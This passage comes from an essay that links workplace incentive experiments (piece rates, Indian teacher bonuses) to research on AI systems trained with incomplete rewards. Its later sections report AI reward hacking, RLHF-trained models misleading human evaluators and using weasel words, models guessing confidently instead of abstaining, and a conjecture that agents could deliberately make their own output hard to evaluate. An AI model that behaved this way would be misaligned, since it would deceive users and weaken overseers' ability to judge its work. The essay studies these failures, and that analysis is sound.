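The packers may instead have been repaying their employer for higher pay, since they earned about $1.60 an hour more under the piece rate. To test this, Al-Ubaydli and colleagues paid another group $18 an hour, twice the flat wage, with no piece rate. Output and packing errors barely changed. Recording errors fell by about half as much as under the piece rate, and the fall was not statistically significant after adjustment for differences between workers. Gratitude for an extra $1.60 an hour is therefore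 unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

### Teachers and their pupils' test scores

Holmstrom and Milgrom began with the case of paying teachers for test scores, and the largest experiment discussed here concerns that case. In *Teacher Performance Pay* (2011), Muralidharan and Sundararaman studied 300 government-run primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, India. In 100 schools, each teacher could earn a bonus for improving her own pupils' scores in mathematics and language. In another 100, the bonus depended on the whole school's results. The remaining 100 were the comparison group. Bonuses averaged about 3 per cent of a teacher's annual salary.

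After two years, pupils in the schools with bonuses were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. The average of the two, 0.22, would move a median pupil up about nine percentile points. Individual bonuses raised scores by 0.28 standard deviations and school bonuses by 0.15.

Pupils also did better in science and social studies, for which teachers received no bonus. One teacher usually taught a class all its subjects, so she could easily have moved time from science to mathematics. Muralidharan and Sundararaman found gains on both conceptual and mechanical questions, which suggests that teachers did more than drill their pupils.

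Science scores don't directly measure teachers' effort on science, though. Children who read better can learn more from the same science lesson, so their science scores might rise even if the teacher spent slightly less time on the subject. The experiment shows only that science scores, which teachers were not paid for, did not suffer.

#### Room for more effort

Muralidharan and Sundararaman attribute the result partly to how little teaching took place before the bonus. Earlier research had found that a quarter of Indian primary teachers were absent on any given day and fewer than half were teaching. The bonus did not improve attendance, but teachers who were present taught more, and more effectively.

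A test-score bonus can help pupils in a school where teachers do little but harm them in one where teachers already work hard. Suppose an hour of good teaching adds 3 units to what pupils learn, and an hour of drilling for the test adds 2. A teacher who teaches well for only two hours a day and does nothing else adds 6 units. If the bonus leads her to drill for five hours instead, she adds 10, so her pupils gain even though drilling is the worse method. A teacher who already taught well for five hours would fall from 15 units to 10 if she made the same switch.

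Muralidharan and Sundararaman also suggest that the gap in quality between drilling and other teaching may be smaller in India than elsewhere, because exams are so central to its schools that preparing for them resembles ordinary good teaching. They designed the bonuses to reward progress by pupils at every level, so that teachers would have less reason to concentrate on a few. Their results may therefore not apply to a cruder scheme.

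#### Gains that did not last in Kenya

A randomised trial in Kenya gave less encouraging results. As Muralidharan and Sundararaman summarise it, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) offered teachers of grades 4 to 8 a group bonus based on test scores. Scores rose during the scheme, but the gains did not last after it ended. Glewwe and colleagues concluded that teachers had worked on raising short-term scores rather than on lasting learning.

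The neglected outcome in the Kenyan trial is what pupils remember later. Hong and colleagues count the trial among the studies with no adverse effect on unrewarded measures, so whether it shows such an effect depends on whether later memory counts as a separate outcome. Muralidharan and Sundararaman caution that the effects of almost all educational programmes seem to fade once the programmes stop, so fading alone does not prove that teachers taught to the test.

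Two trials, in New York and Tennessee, found that performance pay for teachers had no effect on pupils' learning. They provide little evidence about effort substitution, because a bonus that doesn't improve the rewarded result gives no reason to expect unrewarded results to get worse.

### Referees and bank branches

Journal referees, who advise an editor on whether to publish an article, do skilled work that is hard to measure. Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014) paid referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* for submitting their reports before a deadline. According to Hong and colleagues, the referees became significantly faster and the quality of their recommendations did not change, but their reports to the articles' authors became slightly shorter.

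The editor knew who had written each recommendation, but the authors received anonymous reports. Under the same incentive, the same reviewers therefore maintained the work that carried their names but wrote slightly shorter anonymous reports. A shorter report isn't necessarily a worse one.

Manthei and Sliwka (2014) used data from an experiment that a retail bank ran. Hong and colleagues report that objective performance measures increased profits there, even though the employees had several tasks. Profit is closer to a bank's ultimate goal than a count of loans or new accounts, but it may not reflect losses that appear later, such as when a loan goes bad or a customer gradually moves her business elsewhere.

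### Why quality fell in some workplaces and not in others

The idea that workers respond to what they think their employer can see fits more of these results than any other single explanation. Quality fell in Fujian, where workers thought defects could not be traced to them, although inspectors were tracing every one. Quality did not fall at Wanlida when the firm reported defects by team, and referees reduced their effort only on anonymous work. The bonuses in Fehr and Schmidt's laboratory experiment depended on visibility in the same way.

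An employer who can see the work can also penalise poor quality, even if the contract describes only a piece rate. Hong and colleagues mention a study by Edward Lazear (2000) of workers who fitted car windscreens for a piece rate. The workers had to refit any defective windscreen at their own cost, so quality affected their earnings. Good quality in such a firm is therefore not evidence that workers look after a task they aren't paid for.

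None of these workplace experiments randomized whether the employer could see the results it didn't pay for. The two studies at Wanlida also differ in their tasks and bonuses, and a referee's two documents also differ in who reads them. VoxChina's *Money or Monitoring* describes a more suitable design, in which researchers at a Chinese firm assigned workers to extra visits by an independent team separately from their financial incentives. Using that design with a bonus for output and a secret check on quality would show how much visibility protects work the bonus doesn't reward.

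Whether workers already had an incentive for output explains less. It fits the contrast between flat wages and piece rates in Fujian, subject to the doubts about targets and tasks described above. It doesn't explain the other experiments, because the workers in Hossain and List's study and the Indian teachers all started from fixed pay, and their bonuses did not worsen the results that the bonuses didn't reward.

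Room for more effort cannot be the full explanation either. The flat-wage workers in Fujian had plenty of room, since a letter of thanks alone raised their output by about 21 per cent, yet the bonus still lowered the quality of their work. The Indian teachers' case differed because progress in a paid subject could help pupils in an unpaid one, whereas packing a box faster does not help a worker pack it correctly.

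Long-term employment seems to protect unpaid work only if the employer can tell who did it. The Fujian workers were regular employees with a future at the firm, but a manager can't hold a defect against a worker if he doesn't know whose it is. The envelope packers had only a two-day job but still had a reputation to protect. They had heard that they would return on the second day only if their work on the first was satisfactory, and the agency might offer more jobs to people who did well. *The Behavioralist Visits the Factory* (2012), the published version of Hossain and List's study, finds that a continuing relationship can sustain a bonus's effect over time even without conditions attached to the bonus, but it does not show that the relationship protects quality.

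Professional norms are the hardest explanation to assess, because none of these studies measured them separately. Referees may care about giving an editor sound advice, but they also know that the editor will remember their names. A strong norm of hard work probably doesn't explain the Indian results, since many teachers were absent or not teaching. Gratitude has a little more support. Hong and colleagues cite two experiments, one with a high piece rate and one with a high flat wage for data entry, in which workers responded to generous pay by improving quality that didn't affect their earnings. But the packers who received 18 dollars an hour hardly responded, perhaps because their concern for future work already made them careful.

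The length of an experiment affects what it can detect. Hong and colleagues' letters described a short-term scheme, usually lasting a day, so workers had little time to learn which shortcuts were safe and managers had no time to hear customer complaints. The Indian study lasted two years, long enough for teachers to learn how to raise scores with little effort, and it still found no harm. In Kenya, the possible harm became visible only after the bonuses had stopped.

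## Formal models of AI systems with incomplete rewards

Many workers in the field experiments had reasons to take care over the unpaid parts of their jobs, since their employer might notice bad work and some hoped for more work later. Formal models of AI systems usually leave out such motives. They contain a reward, a limited resource and sometimes a share of the designer's goal. Researchers use them to work out how much of the resource the system devotes to things the reward omits.

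### How far a reward resembles a contract

In reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI systems, the system tries actions, a reward function scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the reward function to a contract because the two have gaps for similar reasons. Reward designers, like people who draft contracts, cannot foresee every circumstance, and they may decide that covering more of them isn't worth the effort. They may also deliberately leave some gaps to fill later, once they know more.

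An AI system gets its goal from its designer, so it conflicts with the designer only if the stated reward differs from what the designer wants. The system will then pursue a high reward even when doing so harms the designer's interests. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such a system *weakly strategic*, to distinguish it from one that might rewrite its reward function or manipulate people. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes their work as mostly conceptual and instead treats reward design as an optimisation problem.

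Training an AI system differs from paying a worker because it changes the agent itself. The system does not decide whether to accept the job, so nothing corresponds to the fixed sum that persuades a worker to take it. The designer also need not compensate the system for tedious work or risk. Noise in the reward may slow or mislead learning, but the risk adjustment in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula has no obvious counterpart. After training, the designer can switch off the reward, and the habits it produced remain.

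Some remedies for incomplete rewards are easier to apply to AI systems than to people. An employer can make a human agent bear all the consequences of his decisions by selling him the business, but only if he has the money to buy it. An AI system needs no money, because the designer can give it a broader reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a social network could reward a photo-tagging system partly for the size of the network, its advertising revenue and the absence of bad publicity. An offensive tag would probably have hurt all three, even if nobody had thought to penalise it. However, it is difficult to trace such distant results back to one tag.

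Weakening the incentive, however, may not change the system's behaviour. A system that only maximizes its reward lacks the satisfaction in work that motivates Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker, and halving every reward doesn't change which behaviour earns the most. A weaker reward for the measured task helps only if something else competes with it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a self-driving car, whose designer may have to weaken the reward for speed so that a much less reliable reward for cooperative driving can have an effect.

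### What effort means for an AI system

Effort substitution requires something scarce. For a factory worker it is time and energy, but researchers have made several different assumptions about what is scarce for AI systems.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an agent that divides a fixed computing capacity *A* between services its owner wants (*a* units) and an unauthorised task (*b* units), with *a* + *b* = *A*. The unauthorised task might be passing performance evaluations without delivering the intended software. The owner decides how much capacity to give the agent but cannot enforce how the agent uses it. The agent neglects one use because the same unit of capacity can't serve both, not because it finds either use unpleasant.

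*Teaming Up with AI* (2026) defends a model closer to the one used for human workers, in which the agent maximises the user's payment minus the cost of the computation it uses. It argues that the companies providing AI agents face this trade-off, and that agents may acquire the same trade-off through design or training. Some AI systems already decide how long to think about a problem. An agent of this kind might do less thorough work even when more computation is available, whereas an agent with a fixed computation budget and no cost of effort would use the whole budget.

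The environment can also limit what the reward covers. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) models agents whose task ends when a budget runs out. One example is an assistant whose user may become dissatisfied and leave. The assistant's reward excludes anything that happens after the conversation ends, but a disruptive answer may harm the user long afterwards.

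A designer's response should depend on which resource is limited. More computation could help a system that runs out of it, but would not ease a limit on a reader's attention or a company's money.

### Pushing some attributes too far

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models scarcity as a constraint on the environment. The state of the world has several attributes, and the designer always prefers more of each, but limited resources prevent all of them from being high at once. The designer can include only some of the attributes in the reward, and the system keeps changing the world to raise that reward as far as possible.

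One model describes a system that recommends content to the users of a platform. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designer puts only revenue and engagement in the reward, because well-being in particular is very hard to measure.

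Suppose that the platform starts with little revenue and engagement but a lot of diversity and well-being, and that the system shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first:

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

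At first the system does what the designer hoped for. It gives up a little diversity for a lot of revenue, and the total rises to its maximum of 20. After that, trading more diversity for revenue lowers the total, but the reward keeps rising, so someone watching only the reward would see steady progress.

The loss in this example is limited because the system has no reason to push diversity or well-being below zero. The main theorem covers cases where omitted attributes can fall much further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, the outcome eventually becomes arbitrarily bad whichever attributes the reward omits. First, a large enough change to the world in any direction must be impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough.

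The first condition holds, for instance, if the attributes don't affect each other's value or cost, and the value of an extra unit of an attribute shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, while the cost of providing it does not. Suppose there are two attributes, s₁ and s₂, whose sum cannot exceed zero. Each contributes 1 − e^(−s) to the total value, so each further increase adds less value and each further decrease removes more. Starting from (0, 0), where the value is 0, a system rewarded only for s₁ will push s₂ down to its floor. The final value is about −1.1 if the floor is −1, −18 if it is −3, and −146 if it is −5.

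Without the first condition, omitting an attribute can be harmless. If each unit of either attribute were always worth 1, moving five units from s₂ to s₁ would leave the total value unchanged. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every incomplete reward leads to disaster. It also doesn't establish how soon the damage occurs, and in the recommender example a system that stopped partway would have done a lot of good.

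NeurIPS's 2020 meta-review of the conference version mentions reviewers' doubts about how well the results apply to real settings. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah calls the work a nice formalisation of several important ideas, but elsewhere in the same issue he says he doesn't much like the picture of AI risk as a maximiser pursuing the wrong reward. He adds that this is probably a minority view. If trained systems do not fully maximise a reward, the eventual outcome described in the theorem may never occur.

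#### Holding the rest constant, or changing the reward

One of the two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive is to keep the system from changing any attribute that the reward omits. Any increase in the reward then makes the designer better off, provided the reward values the included attributes as the designer does. But the designer has to prevent changes to a large and partly unknown set of attributes, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult.

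The other remedy is to let the designer change the reward, or switch the system off, at regular intervals. This is not enough if the system might greatly reduce an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in reward. The only guaranteed way to avoid a loss would then be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is *efficient*, meaning it takes from omitted attributes only what it needs to raise the named ones.

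With an efficient system, the designer should include in the reward the attributes that currently give the most value per unit of resource. At the start of the recommender example these are revenue and engagement, so the original reward is right. It stops being right when all four attributes reach 5, and the designer should stop the system at that point. To do so in time, she needs a system that doesn't change the world faster than she can react and doesn't prevent her from changing the reward.

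Combining the remedies gives the strongest result. The designer names the attributes with the highest and lowest returns, and the system changes only those two. In the example, the system could first trade diversity against revenue until both are 5, which raises the total from 16 to 18. Doing the same with well-being and engagement then raises it to 20. Under the model's assumptions, repeating this process always leads to the best possible outcome.

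These remedies require much more of the designer than the original reward did. She can include only a few attributes in the reward at a time, but she has to observe every attribute and know how much it is worth. In the terms used for human contracts, community well-being would have to be observable even though she can't put it in the reward, so the remedies offer little help with results that nobody observes.

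### How much effort a reward diverts

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts the multitask model more directly. An agent divides a budget B, such as computation, among several dimensions of quality. Effort eᵢ on dimension i produces quality gᵢ(eᵢ), with diminishing returns. The true weight of that quality to the designer is wᵢ, and its weight in the reward is rᵢ, which is zero if the dimension is unmeasured.

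The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, describes how far the reward rather than the designer's goal drives the agent's behaviour. The agent acts as if dimension i had the weight

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ

At λ = 0 the system would do exactly what the designer wants, and at λ = 1 it would follow only the reward. Wang and Huang claim only that the system behaves as if it followed such a formula, not that it contains one.

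The agent neglects unmeasured dimensions because the reward makes effort on measured ones more valuable to it. Suppose dimension 1 is measured and dimension 2 is not. Under the division of effort that is best for the designer, the last unit is worth the same to her on either dimension, so w₁g₁′ = w₂g₂′, where g′ is the quality added by one more unit of effort. At this division, the agent values another unit at (λr₁ + (1 − λ)w₁)g₁′ on dimension 1 and (1 − λ)w₂g₂′ on dimension 2. The (1 − λ) terms are equal, so another unit is worth λr₁g₁′ more to the agent on the measured dimension. The agent therefore moves effort towards that dimension until diminishing returns close the gap.

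Wang and Huang call this reward hacking, although the agent in their model never cheats on the measured dimension and only neglects the other.

Suppose that both dimensions have a true weight of 1, that quality is the square root of effort, and that the reward covers only the first dimension, with r = 1. Doubling the quality of one dimension takes four times the effort, so the agent puts four times as much effort into a dimension with twice the weight. At λ = 0.5, the agent's weights are 1 and 0.5, so it puts 80% of its effort into the first dimension and 20% into the second.

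| λ | Effort on measured dimension | Effort on unmeasured dimension | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 4% | 17% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 29% |

At λ = 0.5 the agent has moved most of its effort away from the unmeasured dimension, but the designer loses only 5 per cent of the value. The quality of that dimension falls by 37 per cent, much less than the effort on it, because the agent removes the least productive units of effort. The measured dimension improves by 26 per cent. An observer who records only where the effort went could easily overestimate the harm.

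The same shift can also greatly reduce the value of the result. If the designer needs both qualities, so that the value is their product rather than their sum, an 80/20 division loses 20 per cent of the value and a 96/4 division loses about 62 per cent. For example, a program that nobody can maintain may soon be worth little, however well it passes its tests.

A larger computation budget improves both qualities but changes none of these shares. With twice the computation, the agent at λ = 0.5 still devotes 80 per cent of it to the measured dimension, so the division is as poor as before.

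### Whether distortion is inevitable

Wang and Huang's axioms do not quite imply their conclusion that distortion is inevitable whenever the evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality does.

An exception occurs when the best plan already puts all the effort into the measured dimension. Suppose the true weights are 4 and 1, the budget is 1, and effort e produces a quality of ln(1 + e). The designer would put the whole budget into the first dimension, because even the last bit of effort there is worth twice as much as the first bit on the second. An agent rewarded only for the first dimension does the same, so the incomplete reward causes no loss. Ruling this out requires assuming that the first bit of effort on any dimension is extremely productive. Wang and Huang discuss this assumption but do not include it among their axioms.

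A more important exception arises because the axiom allows the evaluation to compress quality in any way, while the proof covers only evaluators that score some dimensions separately and ignore the rest. For example, an evaluator that gives a program a single mark equal to its correctness plus its readability satisfies the axiom, because it reports one number about two qualities. If the designer values the two equally, an agent that maximises the mark does exactly what she wants.

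Wang and Huang argue against using a single overall score because it controls only one direction in the space of qualities and leaves all the others free. But one direction is enough if it matches the designer's values. In Baker's terms, distortion depends on the angle between the measure and the value, so the number of dimensions doesn't determine it. Nobody knows how to build a score that matches a designer's values perfectly, so some distortion is likely in practice. Wang and Huang's result for dimensions that the reward ignores completely holds under the assumptions about effort, but it doesn't show that all finite evaluation must fail.

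### More tools and less coverage

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as AI agents gain tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, which is whether the agent uses it properly. Each pair of tools can add another, such as whether the agent passes the right output from one to the other. If every pair matters, 10 tools create 10 + 45 = 55 dimensions and 100 tools create 100 + 4,950 = 5,050. A company that evaluates five dimensions per tool would cover 91 per cent of the dimensions with 10 tools, but only about 10 per cent with 100.

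If the number of dimensions grows with the square of the number of tools and the evaluation budget grows more slowly, the share of dimensions the company covers must approach zero. But the tools may not interact so widely. If each of 100 tools works with only three others, there are 150 pairs instead of 4,950, and a budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools can cover a constant share of them. This share also gives every dimension equal weight, so a company that checked only the few combinations its customers use could have low coverage and still measure most of what matters.

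Wang and Huang's inference from low coverage to severe distortion is weaker. They argue that distortion rises with incompleteness and cite their first proposition, but that proposition only compares an incomplete evaluation with the ideal, not with another incomplete evaluation. In their model, distortion can fall as coverage falls.

The table extends the square-root example to many equally valued dimensions, with r = 1 for each measured one.

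| Share of dimensions measured | Value lost at λ = 0.5 | Value lost at λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 0% |
| 1 in 2 | 5.1% | 16.8% |
| 1 in 6 | 4.7% | 25.5% |
| 1 in 20 | 2.1% | 19.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 6.6% |

As the reward covers fewer dimensions, the loss first rises and then falls. When the reward covers only one of 100 dimensions, the agent at λ = 0.8 spends about a fifth of its effort on that dimension, which is far too much, but divides the rest evenly among the other 99. If the reward covered nothing, the agent would follow only the designer's goal, and there would be no distortion.

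The claim that severity keeps growing also requires the reward to put more weight on each measured dimension as the share of measured dimensions shrinks. If only one dimension in a hundred were measured and it had a weight of 100 instead of 1, the loss at λ = 0.8 would be 88 per cent. This weighting may be realistic if training exerts the same total pressure however few dimensions the reward covers, but the axioms do not imply it. Even then, the loss cannot exceed all of the value, so severity can grow "without bound" only in absolute terms, as more tools increase what an ideal agent could achieve.

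As a direct test, Wang and Huang propose giving the same model more tools and checking whether the qualities nobody evaluates get worse. They do not report running this experiment.

### Predicting neglect before deployment

Employers rarely know exactly how a performance measure responds to each kind of work. Wang and Huang see an advantage for designers of AI systems, who can inspect the reward model, the program that produces the reward. They propose a *distortion index* for each dimension:

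Dᵢ = (agent's weight on i) / (designer's weight on i)

The index equals 1 − λ for an unmeasured dimension and 1 − λ + λrᵢ/wᵢ for a measured one. One proposal is that a designer calculate it for every dimension before releasing a system and monitor those with extreme values. A high value indicates that the system may put too much effort into that dimension. For example, if people who rate answers tend to prefer pleasant ones to correct ones, the index for user satisfaction will be high, and the model predicts that the system will flatter users.

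The index is useful for comparing dimensions, but its absolute level can mislead. According to Wang and Huang, a measured dimension gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. In the two-dimension example with λ = 0.5, lowering the reward weight to 0.5 gives the measured dimension an index of 0.75, which by this rule means too little effort. But it receives 69 per cent of the effort instead of the ideal 50, because the other dimension's index is only 0.5. The budget is fixed, so the split depends only on the ratio between the two indices. The index for unmeasured dimensions also stays at 1 − λ however many tools the agent has, so it cannot show distortion growing with the number of tools.

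#### Finding λ and r

The calculation requires both λ and the reward weights. Wang and Huang propose estimating λ by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. This may work for a worker who stops caring about a bonus once it ends, but a trained system keeps the habits that the reward produced. A coding agent that has learned to ignore readability may write the same unreadable code whether or not it is being evaluated. The estimate of λ would then be close to zero even though past rewards had shaped the agent's behaviour, because the comparison measures only its response to current evaluation.

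Even perfect data on how an agent divides its effort would not be enough to determine λ. An 80/20 division is equally consistent with λ = 0.5 and a reward weight of 1, or λ = 0.2 and a reward weight of 4. Wang and Huang also suggest checking whether an agent's choices under different budgets and prices are consistent enough to come from some fixed objective. Passing this check would support the general approach, but it would not separate λ from the reward weight.

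The reward weights are also hard to find. A reward model takes in text and returns a score, with no input labelled "readability" whose effect a designer could look up. Nadaf's (2026) *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, implements the index but changes its meaning. It omits λ and measures how poorly a set of test probes covers each dimension, so a high value indicates neglect, the opposite of what it indicates in the original index.

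Nadaf also compared two ways of finding which internal components of a reward model matter, using about 695 pairs of answers for each of two models. One method measures how much each component adds to the score. The other swaps a component's activity between a good and a bad answer and records how the score changes. The resulting rankings disagreed, with an average correlation of −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. This is a reason not to assume that we understand a mechanism because we can observe it, although the comparison covered components rather than qualities such as readability.

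### Agents that weaken their own evaluation

So far, the agent has taken the evaluation as given. Wang and Huang also consider agents that make the evaluation worse, though they label this part of their work as conjecture. A more capable agent may produce longer and more complicated work, which is harder to assess even if the agent isn't trying to hide anything. They also suppose that an agent could deliberately spend part of its budget on making its output hard to evaluate.

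They expect an agent to start manipulating its evaluation only above some threshold of capability. A weak agent gains more from using its whole budget on the work, but further work brings diminishing returns as the budget grows, and at some point the agent could gain more by confusing the evaluator. They suggest that near this threshold, a more capable agent might leave the designer worse off. They admit that the argument is incomplete because they have not shown that the net benefit of manipulation moves in only one direction as capability grows. If it can rise and fall repeatedly, there may be more than one threshold. The model also assumes that the agent knows how to degrade its evaluation, so it doesn't show whether a trained system would discover how to do this.

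### When qualities come linked together

Most of these calculations assume that effort on one dimension affects only that dimension. Wang and Huang recognise that careful reasoning may make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, and they argue that such links reduce distortion but do not remove it. The square-root example supports their argument. If effort on the measured dimension also improves the unmeasured one by half as much, the loss at λ = 0.5 falls from 5 per cent to about 2 per cent.

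They do not discuss cases where effort on the measured dimension lowers the unmeasured one. If it lowers it by half as much, the loss rises to 13 per cent. A coding agent is in this situation when it adds a special case for every failing test. A designer therefore needs to know how the qualities affect each other as well as which ones the reward covers.

In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) build such links into the set of outputs a model can produce, and compare them to the cost links in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory. Each copy of the model has a computation budget and a reward, which represents the instructions in a prompt rather than training. The reward can refer only to broad features, but the designer cares about finer details.

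Suppose an AI system can produce a desirable quality only with an equal amount of one of two faults. One copy's output contains one unit of the quality and one of the first fault, and another copy's contains one unit of the quality and one of the second fault. If the designer keeps only what the two outputs have in common, the quality remains and both faults disappear. No reward could make a single copy produce this result. A larger budget would not help either, because in this formal model it increases the amount of output but not the range of possible mixtures.

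Combining outputs can also make up for a vague reward. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan asked the language model GPT-4o-mini for lists of research papers, using prompts that could mention only "computer science theory" and "economics". They wanted a list balanced between complexity theory and macroeconomics. The closest list from a single prompt was about 74 per cent complexity theory and had no macroeconomics. Merging the lists from two separate prompts gave 43 per cent complexity theory and 47 per cent macroeconomics. When prompts could name these two topics directly, a single prompt produced a balanced list, so merging had made up for the imprecise prompts.

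In another test, one prompt asked for papers on blockchains or cryptography and a second for papers on blockchains or distributed systems. Keeping only what the two lists shared left a mixture with 67 per cent of papers on blockchains, 22 per cent on distributed systems and none on cryptography. The closest single prompt matched this mixture on blockchains and cryptography, but 39 per cent of its papers were on distributed systems. These are small demonstrations, averaged over 30 trials, and a language model classified the papers by their titles alone.

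The method offers one way around Holmstrom and Milgrom's objection that an employer can't make one worker responsible for how quickly a shirt is made and another for its quality. Each copy produces a complete output, and the designer combines the best parts of both. This is easy with lists, because a list with half its entries missing is still usable. It is much harder with programs, because the readable parts of one may not run with the correct parts of another.

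## Training experiments with misspecified rewards

To test whether AI systems neglect what their rewards omit, researchers train a system on a reward that covers some of the qualities they want and score the other qualities separately. The separate scores don't affect training, just as the defects that Hong and colleagues' inspectors counted in Fujian didn't affect workers' pay. Researchers often call the training reward the *proxy* reward and the score for what they really want the *gold* or *true* reward. They record both at intervals during training because an omitted quality may rise before it falls.

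Many recent experiments on language models use a training algorithm called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose a coding model writes eight programs for one task and four pass the tests. GRPO makes programs like those four more likely, whether or not they are readable. If readable programs pass as often as unreadable ones, GRPO doesn't consistently make the model's programs more or less readable.

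A quality that the reward omits does not necessarily decline. When it does, one possible cause is displaced effort, where the model spends a limited allowance of text or computation on the rewarded result. The reward may also favour the fault itself, as when programs full of special cases pass more tests than clean ones. Or the model may lose a skill it no longer practises, because training changes the weights that skill depends on.

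### Early results

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments for *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). In a traffic simulation, for example, the designer wants short commutes and little acceleration, to reduce carbon emissions. A flawed reward might give acceleration too little weight, replace commute time with a different quantity meant to capture the same thing, or cover only part of the road network. The researchers trained agents on each flawed reward and scored them on the true one. The true reward fell in some cases but not all, and sometimes it fell abruptly once the agents were capable enough to find a different strategy.

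In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one reward model in place of human judges as the gold standard, and trained language models on proxies that imitated it. As a language model moved further from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. The curve changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so they could predict where the peak would be. Because the gold standard was also a model, the experiment measured disagreement between two reward models, which may differ from the loss to a human user.

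According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), later researchers found the same rise and fall in a training method that uses no separate reward model. The paper also notes that the 2022 work varied the number of human comparisons behind the proxy but didn't produce a formula for their effect. Later researchers have often taken the proxy as given, without examining how far training can go with a certain amount of data.

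### Approval without truth

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a language model for answers that people are likely to prefer, so truth affects the reward only to the extent that people recognise it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that on a question-answering task, evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent after a model was trained on a task-specific reward, and from 40.8 to 48.2 per cent after training on a general one. When the researchers used a more accurate reward, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often, and their answers became more correct. This suggests that the original reward favoured wrong answers that sounded convincing.

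A decline after RLHF can come from the supervised stage of training, in which the model imitates sample answers, rather than from the reward. In *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024), accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests truthfulness, fell by an average of 25 per cent, and most of the fall came from the supervised stage. A researcher who compared only the first and last versions of the model would have wrongly blamed the preference reward for most of the decline.

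*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48 per cent, to more than 80 per cent. On the Marketplace benchmark, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead). Evaluators probably gave higher ratings to answers that contained such language. Displaced effort is an unlikely explanation, because a weasel phrase is no shorter than a plain one.

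### Confidence and refusals

For mathematics and code, developers often replace human approval with an automatic check, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A correct answer usually gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0. "I don't know" therefore gets 0, while a guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right gets 0.05 on average.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that training of this kind can reduce models' refusal rate on unanswerable mathematics problems by more than 80 per cent. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) argues that some reported gains in accuracy also come from turning refusals into confident answers. For example, a model might answer 60 of 100 questions before training and get 50 right, then answer all 100 after training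 and get 58 right. Its accuracy would rise by 8 percentage points, but its wrong answers would rise from 10 to 42.

A model that answers every question could still warn the user when it is guessing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) affects such warnings. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a modestly sized language model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the needed paragraphs from many questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They rewarded only correctness, and after training they asked the model to state its confidence in each answer.

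The answers were sorted into ten groups by stated confidence, and calibration error was the average gap between a group's confidence and its share of correct answers. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero.

| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
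| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training with a reward for correctness alone probably raised the model's confidence similarly on HotpotQA and the other six tasks, although calibration error fell on HotpotQA and rose on the others. If a model is overconfident throughout, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, average confidence rose from about 93 per cent to nearly 100 per cent on both HotpotQA and the other tasks. The error fell on HotpotQA only because accuracy rose there by 23 points. After training, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

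The cause of the extra confidence is less clear than the cause of the extra guessing. The model didn't state its confidence during training, so the reward could not have directly favoured high confidence ratings. A habit of answering firmly may have spread to the confidence statements, or the model may have lost some of its limited ability to judge its own answers.

### A reward that pays for bluffing

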